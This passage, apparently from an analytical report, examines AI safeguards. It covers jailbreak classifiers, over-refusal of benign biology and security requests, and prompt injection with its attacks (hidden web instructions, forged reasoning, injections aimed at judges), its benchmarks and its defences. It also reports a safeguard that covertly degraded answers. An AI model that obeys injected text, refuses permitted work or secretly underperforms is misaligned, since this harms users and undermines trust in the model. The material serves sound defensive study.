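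Cunningham and colleagues report that nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system, meaning one that succeeds on all eight questions. The one serious jailbreak succeeded on six or seven, and seven would count as universal under a looser rule like FAR.AI's, although the two tests graded answers differently. Testers did find universal jailbreaks for all three earlier versions. By May 2026, some of the attacks that Zhu and colleagues collected could usually get past Anthropic's biology classifier.

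### What the model's own training contributes

A filtered system's resistance to attack says little about RLHF unless someone also tests the model without the filters. Sharma and colleagues did this with a random tenth of the prompts from their red-teaming programme:

| Safeguards | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | about 16% |
| Safety training | about 14% |
| Safety training and input classifier | 2% |
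| Safety training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

Safety training stopped about one in eight of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, and the two classifiers stopped about 96% of the rest. Training had a similar effect in the automated test, where the trained model resisted 14% of prompts that had all worked on a model without safety training.

These results understate the effect of training, because the prompts in the first test came from people trying to beat a model that already had safety training, so they left out most of the requests that training stops easily. In the tests by Wei and colleagues, training stopped nearly all undisguised requests. Against people who have prepared an attack, though, most of the protection seems to come from the filters.

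The success rate without safeguards was also low, probably because participants had changed the questions so much that even a model that refused nothing often gave an answer that didn't count. The classifiers in the table belonged to the prototype that refused 44% of ordinary traffic. Sharma and colleagues report that an improved version did even better on the same prompts while refusing about 1.74% of traffic, but nobody had designed those prompts to beat it.

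Sharma and colleagues added the safeguards in only one order, so their figures don't show how well the filters would work around a model with no safety training. If training also stopped one in eight of the attacks that got past both filters, removing it would raise the final success rate only from 0.5% to about 0.6%. But the increase might be larger if training stopped attacks that the filters were likely to miss.

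Later evidence separates the two less well. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights but different safeguards, so comparing them could show what the filters add. Anthropic (2026) reports in its system card that Fable 5 scores about the same as the weaker Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests, because the filters detect the tests and pass them to Opus 4.8. This shows that the filters recognise ordinary hacking tasks, but not that they would catch disguised ones. CyberScoop reports that Opus 4.8 could reproduce nearly 80% of known flaws in real software when it had no safeguards and 1% when it did, but Anthropic hadn't specified which safeguards it used.

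Cunningham and colleagues assume that the assistant's training matters little. Their first two systems protected different Claude models, but they considered the comparison fair because the 2025 results had shown the classifiers to be the main source of resistance. This assumption is harder to defend for the probe, which depends on the assistant's activations. Some jailbroken models still represent harm internally but fail to refuse, and the probe may work by detecting that representation. Cunningham and colleagues didn't test whether the activity the probe uses comes from safety training or from pretraining.

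The success of filters therefore doesn't show that developers have fixed the weaknesses of RLHF. Anthropic turned to classifiers partly because training hadn't fixed them. In preliminary experiments, Sharma and colleagues trained a model to refuse attacks that had worked, but the refusals often didn't carry over from one setting to another, such as from ordinary text to code. Filters also cover only the subjects their developers choose. The ones Anthropic added for Fable 5 cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model's abilities, and the development of leading AI models. On most other subjects, protection depends mainly on the model's training.

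### Refused and rerouted work

Even a very accurate filter will block more harmless requests than dangerous ones if dangerous requests are rare enough. Suppose one request in 100,000 comes from someone building a weapon. A filter that wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless requests will then block about 50 of them for every dangerous one, even if it never misses an attack.

Anthropic reduces the harm by sending most flagged requests to a weaker model instead of refusing them. When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, that model was Opus 4.8. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reports Anthropic's estimate that the filters would act in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The share was much higher for some professions. SC Media quotes Valentina Palmiotti, IBM's head of offensive security research, saying that Fable 5 refused even to read a blog post if it had any connection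 with cybersecurity. Another researcher found that asking for secure code triggered the filters.

Biologists were affected more, because Anthropic deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. It had no classifier precise enough to separate medical research from weapons work, and waiting for one would have delayed the model by weeks or months. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, August 2026) describes how the company rewrote the classifier's constitution to specify harmless uses and then retrained the classifier. This reduced rerouted biology requests by about 85%. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained restricted, so Anthropic still considered the model unsuitable for professional biology research.

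Fortune (2026) reported that one safeguard would make Fable 5 deliberately give weaker answers to some questions about building advanced AI systems, without telling the user. Researchers and developers objected that they could no longer know whether they were getting the model's best work. Anthropic apologised within days and, Willison reported, replaced the hidden safeguard with a visible switch to Opus 4.8.

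Current Fable models send flagged requests about biology and AI development to Opus 5, and those about offensive hacking to Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the filters also check files and search results, so a user can trigger them without typing anything suspicious. The conversation then stays with the weaker model until the user switches back, and the original request may trigger the filter again. Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before the model writes anything, including those about biology, and says this discourages coordinated attacks on the filters.

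thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, defends the arrangement on the ground that Anthropic would never have released the model to the public without filters. The realistic alternative was to use Opus for every request, not only for the 5% that the filters catch. This is a good answer for someone who occasionally asks about biology, but it offers little to a virologist, whose work falls mostly within that 5%.

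## Prompt injection and the question of whose instructions count

Refusal training and the classifiers around Fable 5 both depend on recognising dangerous subjects, so they give little protection against prompt injection, where the request may be harmless and the model's mistake is following the wrong person's instructions.

### How the attack got its name

In September 2022 Riley Goodside published examples in which GPT-3 was given a passage to translate into French. The passage contained an instruction to ignore the translation request and write a taunt, and GPT-3 wrote the taunt. The next day Simon Willison, a software developer, named the attack in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022). According to Wikipedia, Jonathan Cefalu of the company Preamble had already reported the weakness to OpenAI in May, calling it "command injection".

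Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack on databases. If a program pastes a visitor's text into a database command, a visitor who types a command where a name should go may get the database to run it. Programmers solved this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never runs the text. Willison hoped language models could similarly have one input for instructions and another for data. OpenAI already had a model with two such inputs, but instructions in the data could still take it over. By April 2023, he thought separating the two was extremely difficult, if not impossible, given how language models are built.

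Goodside's example is a direct injection, in which the person using an application overrides the instructions its developer wrote. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect injection, in which the attacker plants instructions in material that the application will read later. They found that Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read the page open in a user's browser, followed instructions on that page even when the user couldn't see them. Attackers could also plant instructions in emails, shared code, or text that people copy from a website and paste into a chat. The attacker doesn't need access to the conversation, and the victim is usually the user.

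Direct injection is easy to confuse with jailbreaking, and in March 2024 Willison complained that people kept using one term for the other. He classes an attack as prompt injection only if an application has joined untrusted text to a trusted prompt, a test that *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces. An attack can be both, for example if hidden text on a web page uses a jailbreak to make the model write something harmful.

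### Why rules about harm don't settle who is in charge

Someone who injects instructions may want something the model should do whenever its user asks, whereas a jailbreaker usually wants something the model should refuse to nearly everyone. In a 2023 talk, Willison imagined an assistant that handles his email. A stranger emails it, asking it to find any messages about password resets, forward them to the stranger and delete the evidence. Willison would have built the assistant to search, forward and delete email.

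A rule based only on the content of a request can't handle this. In the earlier example of the forwarded invoices, the assistant should obey the request if the user wrote it and ignore it if a stranger did. The words are the same in both cases, so the rule has the same result and must be wrong in one of them. Making the list of forbidden content longer doesn't help, because the rule has to take account of the source as well.

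A principle against harm covers blatant leaks of private information, such as sending every password to an unknown address. In more ordinary cases, such as forwarding an invoice, whether the action harms the user depends on whether the user wanted it done, so the model has to work out who asked before it can apply the principle.

### What a constitution can say about it

A developer can add the missing rule, and Claude's constitution already has it. Anthropic wants Claude to treat instructions in documents, search results and tool outputs "as information rather than as commands", whether the user supplied the material or Claude fetched it. If a user shares an email containing instructions, Claude should notice them but decide what to do based on its principals' guidance. Similarly, when one copy of Claude directs others, it should treat their reports as information.

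In the constitution, Anthropic also tells Claude to be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic. If text in the user's part of the conversation claims to come from the business running the application, Claude should normally trust that text no more than it trusts the user. Requests to be more careful are an exception. For example, Claude can follow an unverified instruction not to swear, because it would do that for any user.

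This principle deals with authority, which answers the objection that principles deal only with harm. Claude still has to apply it, though, and knowing where text came from isn't always enough. Suppose a user asks Claude to work through a to-do list in a shared file. That request gives the items some of the user's authority, so a rule against following any instructions in files would stop Claude from doing the task. But if a colleague has added an item telling Claude to publish the whole file, Claude must judge whether the user meant to include that too.

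### Training a ranking of sources

OpenAI tried to train the distinction into a model directly. Chat systems already label each passage of text as a system message from the application's developer, a user message, the model's own output or the output of a tool. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) ranks them in that order, with the system message on top. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction if it fits the purpose of the higher-ranked ones. Otherwise the model should ignore the instruction, or refuse if it can't continue without following it.

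To teach GPT-3.5 Turbo to follow compatible instructions, the researchers had a model split requests into parts. For example, a request for a twenty-line poem in Spanish became three instructions, which they placed at different levels. They then trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to give the same answer it would have given to the whole request.

For conflicting instructions, they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen them. In mathematical terms, if y is a good answer to the conversation without the injected text, training raises

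log P(y | conversation with the injected text)

To generate the injections, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train a second model to write text that misled the first model when placed in search results. They combined all these examples with ordinary ones and used them for supervised fine-tuning and RLHF.

The trained model's defence against attempts to extract its system message improved by 63%. Its resistance to jailbreaks rose by more than 30%, although the researchers had deliberately excluded jailbreaks from this training. The model also sometimes refused or ignored harmless requests. In the training data, every instruction found while browsing was one to ignore. This simplified the problem, since the paper's definition allows for harmless instructions, such as a link that says to click for a score.

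Developers have since built on the idea. OpenAI's gpt-oss models use an order with five levels, from system through developer, user and assistant to tool, as *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) describes. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* trains models to treat a high-priority instruction as a function and a lower one as the data it works on, which is close to what Willison wanted in 2022. (The full reference is *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026).)

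Models follow the ranking less reliably when a tool output conflicts with the user, which is the conflict that matters most for indirect injection. In *IH-Benchmark* (2026), models followed the system message over a conflicting user message 84.6% of the time on average, but the user over a conflicting tool output only 69.6% of the time. *Position, Role or Label?* points out that models that did well on the first kind of conflict didn't reliably do well on the second.

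The database programmers' solution keeps commands and data apart whatever the data contains. A trained ranking does not guarantee this, because the labels are more tokens in the same sequence and the model has only learned to give them weight. *Origin Is All You Need* (2026) argues that standard models therefore have no built-in notion of a source's authority. Training a model to respect labels can also make a wrong label more dangerous. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) explains that if the software around the model puts a stranger's text under a trusted label, the model will give that text more influence.

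Attackers don't always need a false label. In a May 2023 post from his series *Prompt injection* (2025), Willison examined the advice to put markers around untrusted text. He got past the markers with text that contained none of them, but made the task look finished and then set a new one.

### Role confusion

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that such failures happen because models identify who is speaking mainly from how the text sounds, and much less from the labels. A stranger's command on a web page succeeds because it reads like something a user would write.

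To test this, they needed a way to measure which role a model assigns to a piece of text. They took ordinary web text and wrapped the same passages in five different labels: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. (Reasoning is the text a model writes for itself before answering.) They then trained a probe to tell from the model's internal activity which label surrounded each token. Because the passages were identical, the probe could learn only the effect of the labels. For each token t, it gives a score such as

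CoTness(t) = P(reasoning | h_t)

where h_t is the model's internal state at that token and CoT stands for "chain of thought", another name for reasoning.

The researchers tried the probe on a conversation with gpt-oss-20b about gardening. With the correct labels, the model's reasoning scored 85% on average. It still scored 83% when they removed the labels, and 85% when they labelled the entire conversation as user text. They then took 200 real conversations and relabelled users' messages as tool output, which is the situation in an indirect injection. Across four open models, the messages scored between 76% and 88% as user text, and at most 20% as tool output.

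#### Forged reasoning

Ye and colleagues next tested whether this affects what models do. They had another model write fake reasoning in the target's usual style, concluding that a harmful request was allowed, and added it to the request. Six OpenAI models complied with at most 4% of the unmodified requests. With the fake reasoning added, they complied with about 60% on average. The three GPT-5 models complied with 17% to 52%, and the others with more than 80%.

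The quality of the argument hardly mattered. Absurd justifications, such as the colour of the user's shirt, worked about as well as plausible ones. Style mattered a great deal. When the researchers had each forgery rewritten in ordinary prose with the same argument, average success fell from 61% to 10%. They also changed one feature of the style at a time:

| Feature changed | Score as reasoning | Attack success |
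|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 61% |
| Pronouns | 75% | 58% |
| The phrase "The user" | 65% | 42% |
| Sentence structure | 42% | 26% |
| All of the style | 20% | 10% |

(The paper gives these as results for gpt-oss-20b, but elsewhere reports a success rate above 80% for that model.)

This is good evidence that style matters for forged reasoning, since a persuasive argument should have stayed persuasive after the rewriting. The evidence that role confusion is the cause is less direct. Success rose from 9% among the attempts that scored lowest as reasoning to 90% among those that scored highest, but these attempts included both the original and the rewritten forgeries, so part of the rise reflects the difference already found between the two.

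A separate test on agents comes closer to everyday prompt injection. Ye and colleagues hid a command to upload a private file in web pages that an agent had to summarise. They surrounded it with 212 different texts, some of which stated that the command came from the user. In 1,000 attempts, the attack's success rate rose from 2% where the command scored lowest as user text to 70% where it scored highest. The command was the same throughout, so its content can't explain the rise. The score also predicted success after the researchers controlled for the role each text claimed.

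#### How far the explanation reaches

Ye and colleagues conclude that current defences mostly memorise attacks. A model may learn that requests to upload secret files are usually malicious, and refuse them whatever their source. It will then miss new kinds of attack, and will also treat its own user's request to upload a file as suspect. They argue that a model that could identify the source of each instruction would avoid both problems.

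They tested no Claude model, so the results are only indirect evidence about constitutional AI. But OpenAI had trained gpt-oss and o4-mini to reason about written safety policies before answering, which resembles what Anthropic wants Claude to do with its constitution. The forged reasoning often cited an invented policy. A model that consults rules in its reasoning can therefore be vulnerable to text that imitates this reasoning, however good the real rules are. In August 2026 Willison described further research in which models seemed especially likely to follow instructions that had ended up in their reasoning.

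Other work suggests that models encode more about sources than they use. *Readable Before Actionable* (2026) compared sentences that served as instructions with sentences that were only data, such as text in a note to be summarised, and varied the quotation marks separately. A probe could tell them apart with a score of about 0.92, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, even when the formatting was the reverse of that in its training data. Formatting alone gave 0.51. Ye and colleagues tested labels that conflicted with style, which this experiment didn't do, so both results can be right.

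*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) found that the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B showed which of two conflicting instructions the model would follow. The model usually followed the user over the system message, but changing that activity raised its obedience to the system message from 13% to 53%. The experiment covered only four conflicts, over matters such as formatting. If larger models also carry this information, better training might teach them to use it.

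Another option is to change the network. *Origin Is All You Need* proposes attaching a source label to each token's internal representation and limiting how far text from one source can affect the processing of text from another. This would restore the separation Willison had hoped for, provided the application labels its sources correctly.

### Where injected text can reach a constitutional system

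Constitutional AI uses models as critics and judges as well as assistants, and all of them read text that someone else may have written. During critique and revision, the request or the draft could include a statement to the critic that the draft is fine. In an early example of this problem from Willison's 2022 post, Marco Buono wrote an input that hijacked a translation and also instructed the model checking for injections to report none, which it did.

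In the AI-feedback stage, either of the answers being compared could contain text meant to influence the judge. An outsider or the policy itself could have written that text. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), a policy learned to write such text while training against an AI judge. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) lists AI-feedback training among the uses at risk. It also describes JudgeDeceiver, an automated attack on AI judges. Three detection methods missed between 40% and 100% of its injections. A judge that grades how well an assistant resisted an injection is also exposed, because it has to read the injection.

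Nobody appears to have published an attack on the original constitutional AI pipeline of 2022, through either its critic or its judge. The argument that it was vulnerable is based on its design and on attacks against other judges. To attack it, an outsider would have had to get text into Anthropic's training data. The deployed assistant is much easier to reach, because anyone can email its user or publish a page it might read.

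## How often injected instructions succeed against models trained on a constitution

Claude's constitution asks the model to treat instructions in documents and web pages as information. In May 2025 Anthropic tested how well its models did this in about 600 scenarios, where pop-ups, hidden text or other material tried to divert the model from its user's request. The scenarios covered coding platforms, web browsers and everyday tasks such as managing email. The table shows the share of attacks that failed:

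| Safeguards | Sonnet 3.7 | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 74% | 69% | 71% |
| On | 88% | 86% | 89% |

Attackers succeeded against Opus 4 in 29% of cases without safeguards and 11% with them. Anthropic credited the improvement to reinforcement learning aimed at injections and to detectors that could halt the model, but didn't report how much each contributed. Sonnet 3.7, the oldest model, resisted attacks best without safeguards, though its three-point lead over Opus 4 could easily be due to chance.

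### Anthropic's later tests

Anthropic has changed its tests several times since, so the later figures don't form a single series. The ones for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 below come from the news site VentureBeat, which covered the February system card and returned to the subject in *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*. The table now shows the share of attacks that succeeded:

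| Model | Test | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Computer use, any of 200 attempts | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8, May 2026 | Browser use, single attempts | 31.5% | 0.5% |
| Fable 5.1, September 2026 | Browser use, single attempts, new scenarios | 2.64% | 0% |
| Fable 5.1, September 2026 | Computer use, single attempts | 0.07% | 0.07% |

In computer use, the model looks at a screen and operates the mouse and keyboard. The rate for Opus 4.6 looks high partly because it counts an attack as successful in a scenario if any of 200 attempts worked. Single attempts succeeded 17.8% of the time. The number of scenarios also seems to have been small, since 78.6% and 57.1% match 11 and 8 out of 14 when rounded, and Anthropic's September test of computer use had 14 scenarios.

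The success rate depends as much on the kind of task as on the number of attempts. In a restricted coding environment, none of the 200 injection attempts against Opus 4.6 succeeded, even without safeguards.

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, runs a benchmark that makes it easier to compare developers. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single strong attack worked on Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases. The rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with a hundred. Rivals such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 had rates as high as 92%. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one of a hundred would have succeeded over 99% of the time, so Opus 4.5 probably resisted some of the attacks consistently.

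In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a Gray Swan benchmark. However, Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that the model and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking injections, and said Anthropic had obscured the decline with a reassuring headline. Both descriptions can be right, since Mythos 5 scored between Opus 4.8 and the earlier Mythos Preview on coding and computer-use safety tests, and so did worse than one of them.

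The next month, Opus 5 appeared to have almost eliminated successful prompt injection in browsers. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0% for Opus 5, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

By September, Opus 5 looked less secure because the tests had become harder. Anthropic had a new set of 110 browser scenarios, with attacks that testers had developed against Opus 4.7. These attacks succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.09% of attempts without safeguards and in none with safeguards. Anthropic had also added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the Gray Swan results it reported, and the attack success rate against Opus 5 after 15 attempts was now 4.8%.

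Fable 5.1 did better on the expanded benchmark, with attack success rates of 0.1% after one attempt and 1.0% after 15. The best model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most others were between 24% and 53%. This comparison excludes models targeted in the competitions that supplied the attacks, because attacks tailored to a model make it look worse. Claude models had their cybersecurity and biology classifiers switched on, and other developers' models may also have had extra safeguards.

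Even a very low success rate can matter, because an attacker can send the same email to thousands of people. If 0.1% of attempts succeed, an email read by a thousand assistants would hijack one of them on average.

Later in September, Anthropic reported that Opus 5.5 matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test. In October, *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) described an improvement in the small model Haiku 5.5 too.

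### A stronger attacker on the same tasks

Most of the benchmark attacks are fixed, so a model can do well by resisting those particular attacks. To make the test harder, Anthropic uses Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan. Gray Swan trains Shade on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then runs it on the same scenarios against the newest ones, with 200 attempts at each. In 2026 it built a stronger version by training Shade for longer on more varied attacks. The table shows how often attempts succeeded when the models could reason before acting:

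| Model | Earlier Shade | Stronger Shade | Stronger Shade, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

The probes check a tool's output for text that looks like an injected instruction before the model acts on it. They blocked most attacks on three of the models but made little difference to Sonnet 5. Even with probes, Shade succeeded against Fable 5.1 at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios.

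The rise in Opus 5's injection success rate from under 3% to over 90% is the clearest evidence that the rate depends as much on the attacker as on the model. *The attacker moves second* (Nasr et al., 2025) reported that adaptive attacks broke many defences that had looked strong on fixed tests.

The results for Fable 5.1 also show that a filter against jailbreaks made the system more vulnerable to injections. The cybersecurity classifier, meant to stop misuse by users, often mistook the coding tasks for hacking and passed them to Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model. With the stronger Shade, this happened to about 64% of requests, and every successful attack came from them. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack.

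This doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 itself is nearly immune. The classifier determined which requests the model answered, and those may have been easier to defend. Shade had also been trained only on earlier models, so it couldn't have learned weaknesses specific to Fable 5.1.

Anthropic considers the stronger Shade a stress test and doesn't expect such high rates in practice, because real attackers seldom know exactly what task an agent is doing and repeated attempts make them easier to detect. This argument is reasonable for an attack on one company's private system but weaker for a widely sold product, because an attacker can buy a copy and practise on it without alerting anyone.

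*The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test that Anthropic commissioned of auto mode, a setting in its coding tool Claude Code that replaces most requests for the user's permission with automatic safety checks. The testers ran 72 scenarios ten times each and reported an attack success rate of 0.00%. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed a targeted attack that worked roughly 60% to 80% of the time, in a small sample. The commissioned test suggests that attacks like the ones it used seldom work, but Rehberger's attack was of a different kind.

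### Public benchmarks, competitions and the Wharton study

AgentDojo (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is one of the best-known public benchmarks for prompt injection. It gives an agent 97 tasks in simulated email, banking, travel and workplace chat systems, and combines them with injected goals to make 629 security tests. A program checks both whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it did what the attacker wanted, so the benchmark can detect defences that work only by making the agent useless. At launch, attacks succeeded against the best agents in less than 25% of cases, and adding a detector reduced that to 8%.

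Public benchmarks like this are good for comparing defences under the same conditions, but they get easier as developers learn to resist the published attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) says the company's latest models have saturated the commonly used robustness tests. AgentDojo was built to let researchers add new tasks and attacks for this reason.

Open competitions produce new attacks instead of reusing old ones. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 leading models. Indirect injections succeeded 27.1% of the time and direct attacks 5.7%. The competition recorded just over 62,000 successes, or about 3.4% of all attempts, so these rates must be based on a smaller total. The gap was widest for actions the agent was forbidden to take, where indirect injections succeeded 36.8% of the time and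 direct attacks 4.2%. On a selection of attacks from the competition, ten attempts were enough to get nearly every forbidden behaviour from most models.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) reports on a later contest in which attackers had to manipulate an agent without its user noticing. The 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of them worked. Opus 4.5 had the lowest success rate, 0.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest, 8.5%. Some strategies worked on several model families and on 21 of the 41 behaviours tested.

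Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 0.5% of the time in the contest and 4.7% of the time on the Gray Swan benchmark, probably because the contest counts every failed attempt, while the benchmark consists of attacks chosen for their strength. The probability that a particular user will be attacked successfully also depends on how many people are trying, so neither figure measures it.

Hidden instructions in documents also threaten models that only give marks. In *This is an Excellent Paper* (2026), Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues at the Wharton School had models grade 72 student essays and 72 professional research papers out of ten. They added either one sentence or a long paragraph demanding full marks, at the beginning, middle or end of the text. They repeated each combination ten times, for about 40,000 gradings in all.

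The injections had almost no effect on Opus 4.5 and only small effects on GPT-5.2. Gemini 3 Pro resisted most of them, but its scores for the longer papers rose by more than 10 percentage points when the injected paragraph came at the beginning or in the middle. GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, raised its scores by nearly 20 points on average, enough to change many pass/fail decisions.

Models that resisted injections hardly ever told the user that they had found one. The leading models mentioned the injection in 1.4% of gradings, and Opus 4.5 in only 0.1%. A teacher using Opus 4.5 would get a fair mark for the student's work but wouldn't learn that the student had tried to cheat. Wanjura and colleagues used only simple, undisguised injections, so their results don't show how well the models would resist a determined attacker.

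*What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Irarrázaval, 2026) describes an informal test in which a Claude model did even better. Irarrázaval invited the public to email an assistant running on Opus 4.6 and try to make it reveal a secret file. More than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails, and the file never leaked. But the assistant had instructions not to reply, so attackers usually got no feedback. It also inferred from the volume of emails that this was probably a security exercise. Irarrázaval later had it process each message separately, because after one obvious attack it had treated the messages that followed as suspicious.

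That success and the 78.6% loss rate in computer use are both results for Opus 4.6. An assistant that must be persuaded to send a reply gives attackers fewer openings than one that can click on anything on a screen. Reports of injection rates therefore need to describe the agent's tools as well as name the model. In PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, which tests long business tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio, attacks have succeeded on leading models from every provider. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in the result.

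### Training, filters and restricted designs

Developers can train models to resist injections, add filters, or design the agent so that untrusted text can't determine its actions.

OpenAI is trying to update its training as attacks improve. It uses GPT-Red, a model that learns to attack other models through self-play, in which models improve by competing. OpenAI then trains its assistants against the weaknesses GPT-Red finds before releasing them. Training adds no steps for the user and can protect every application that uses the model. But it only makes injections less likely to work, and developers have to repeat it as attackers improve. It can also teach a model to ignore harmless instructions, as happened when OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to prioritize instructions by their source. According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully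 solved.

Filters can protect an agent even when its training fails. Anthropic's auto mode uses probes to check text coming into the model and a separate classifier to check the model's actions. If each missed 10% of attacks independently, only 1% would get past both. But the misses may not be independent, because an attack that resembles ordinary work could get past both. Filters also require extra computing and interrupt work, and Anthropic's injection results for Fable 5.1 don't include how often the probes flagged harmless material. Filters can interfere with each other too, as the cybersecurity classifier did in the coding tests.

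A restricted design can offer an actual guarantee. The leading example is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It extends an earlier proposal by Willison to split an assistant into two models. Suppose a user asks it to send Bob the document he requested in the last meeting, and says that the details are in the meeting notes:

1. A privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a short program: open the notes, find Bob's address and the document's name, fetch the document, send it.
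2. A second model, the quarantined one, reads the notes and fills in the address and the name. It has no tools.
3. An ordinary piece of software runs the program and keeps a record of where each value came from.
4. Before each action, the software checks this record against a security policy. For example, a policy might allow the document to go only to people who already have access to it.

An injection in the notes can't add a step, because the model that wrote the steps never read the notes. Databases separate commands from data in a similar way. The injection can still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's, so CaMeL also needs the policy check. The guarantee depends on correct software and a policy that covers the case, not on either model recognising an attack.

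CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with this protection, compared with 84% for an agent without it, and used nearly three times as many tokens in a typical task. Someone also has to write the policies, and if these are too strict, users will get so many approval requests that they may stop reading them.

CaMeL doesn't suit tasks where a file has to determine the actions, such as working through a shared to-do list. An agent can complete such a task only by letting the file direct it, which gives up much of CaMeL's guarantee. CaMeL also controls only actions, so it doesn't ensure that what a model writes is true. In the Wharton experiment, the harm was a wrong mark, which a quarantined model could still be persuaded to give.

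Restricted designs therefore suit agents with predictable tasks and dangerous tools, such as an agent that pays invoices. A general assistant that must decide what to do based on what it reads still depends on training and filters.

### Whether the constitution makes a difference

Claude models have usually resisted injections better than their competitors in the same tests. These tests don't establish that the constitution, the best-known difference in how Anthropic trains its models, is the reason, because Anthropic also trains its models specifically against injections and has tested them heavily for this weakness. Developers also differ in data, model size and much else.

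Comparing Claude models over time doesn't isolate the constitution's effect either. Anthropic was already using constitutional AI when Opus 4 failed 29% of the time in 2025. It published the new constitution in January 2026, but it also changed its models, injection training and tests between then and September. Any of these changes could explain the lower rates.

Better-behaved Claude models don't always resist injections better. Anthropic found Sonnet 5 less aligned than its more capable recent models, and it did worse than Opus 5 in the company's September audit of misaligned behaviour. Yet the stronger Shade succeeded in 19.47% of attempts on Sonnet 5 and 90.93% on Opus 5. Part of this gap may come from requests that Opus 5's classifiers passed to an older model, but Shade also succeeded against Opus 5 itself. This is the opposite of what we would expect if following the constitution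 were the main source of resistance, but it is only weak evidence against an effect because the audit covers much more than obedience to the constitution.

Without its production safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious user requests less often than the other models Anthropic compared it with, but it resisted injections at least as well as Opus 5. This is also consistent with the view that refusing harmful requests and recognizing whose instructions to follow are different abilities.

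GPT-5.2 did almost as well as Opus 4.5 in the Wharton study, so a model doesn't need Anthropic's constitution to resist simple attacks. But OpenAI also trains its models on written rules and a ranking of sources, so the result doesn't show that a model can resist them without any written principles.

To directly test the effect of the constitution's passages on instructions in documents and tool outputs, researchers would train two copies of a model identically, except that only one would learn from those passages. They would then attack both with the same adaptive attacker and check that both still followed their users' legitimate instructions. No published comparison of Claude with other models does this.

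## The argument that honesty wins a debate, and its weak premises

Prompt injection works because a model mistakes whose instructions it should follow. A debate judge can know who is speaking and still be misled, because a debater may be lying about something the judge can't check. Debate is meant for questions the judge can't check, because its rules are supposed to favor the honest side.

### The premises

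The argument that Irving and colleagues made in 2018 rests on four premises. They call the first their central claim, and the rest of their case depends on the others:

1. It is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie.
2. A hard question can be broken into parts, until the debate reaches one simple enough for the judge to decide.
3. The judge's errors about these simple parts aren't systematic, so a debater can't plan around them.
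4. The debaters are equally able, so each can find the flaws that the other tries to hide.

If all four premises hold, a liar will eventually have to defend a false statement that the judge can check. Training rewards the winner, so both models should learn to be honest. Irving and colleagues hope that the game's Nash equilibria, the pairs of strategies from which neither side gains by changing alone, are all honest, and that ordinary training can find one. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) adds that one of the debaters must be truthful and that both must have the right incentives to argue, so the method also fails if they stop being opponents.

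The full case for an answer includes every point, every reply and every reply to those replies, which is too much for a person to read. A debate can be short because it follows only one line of argument, and the debaters have an incentive to choose the one that matters most. Irving and colleagues compare debate to the board game Go. An amateur who can't evaluate a professional's moves can still watch two professionals play and see who wins.

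This requires strict rules. In the holiday example, Alice should lose if she switches from Alaska to Hawaii after Bob proposes Bali, because she has admitted that her first answer was wrong. This applies even if Hawaii is the best choice.

### What the complexity result proves

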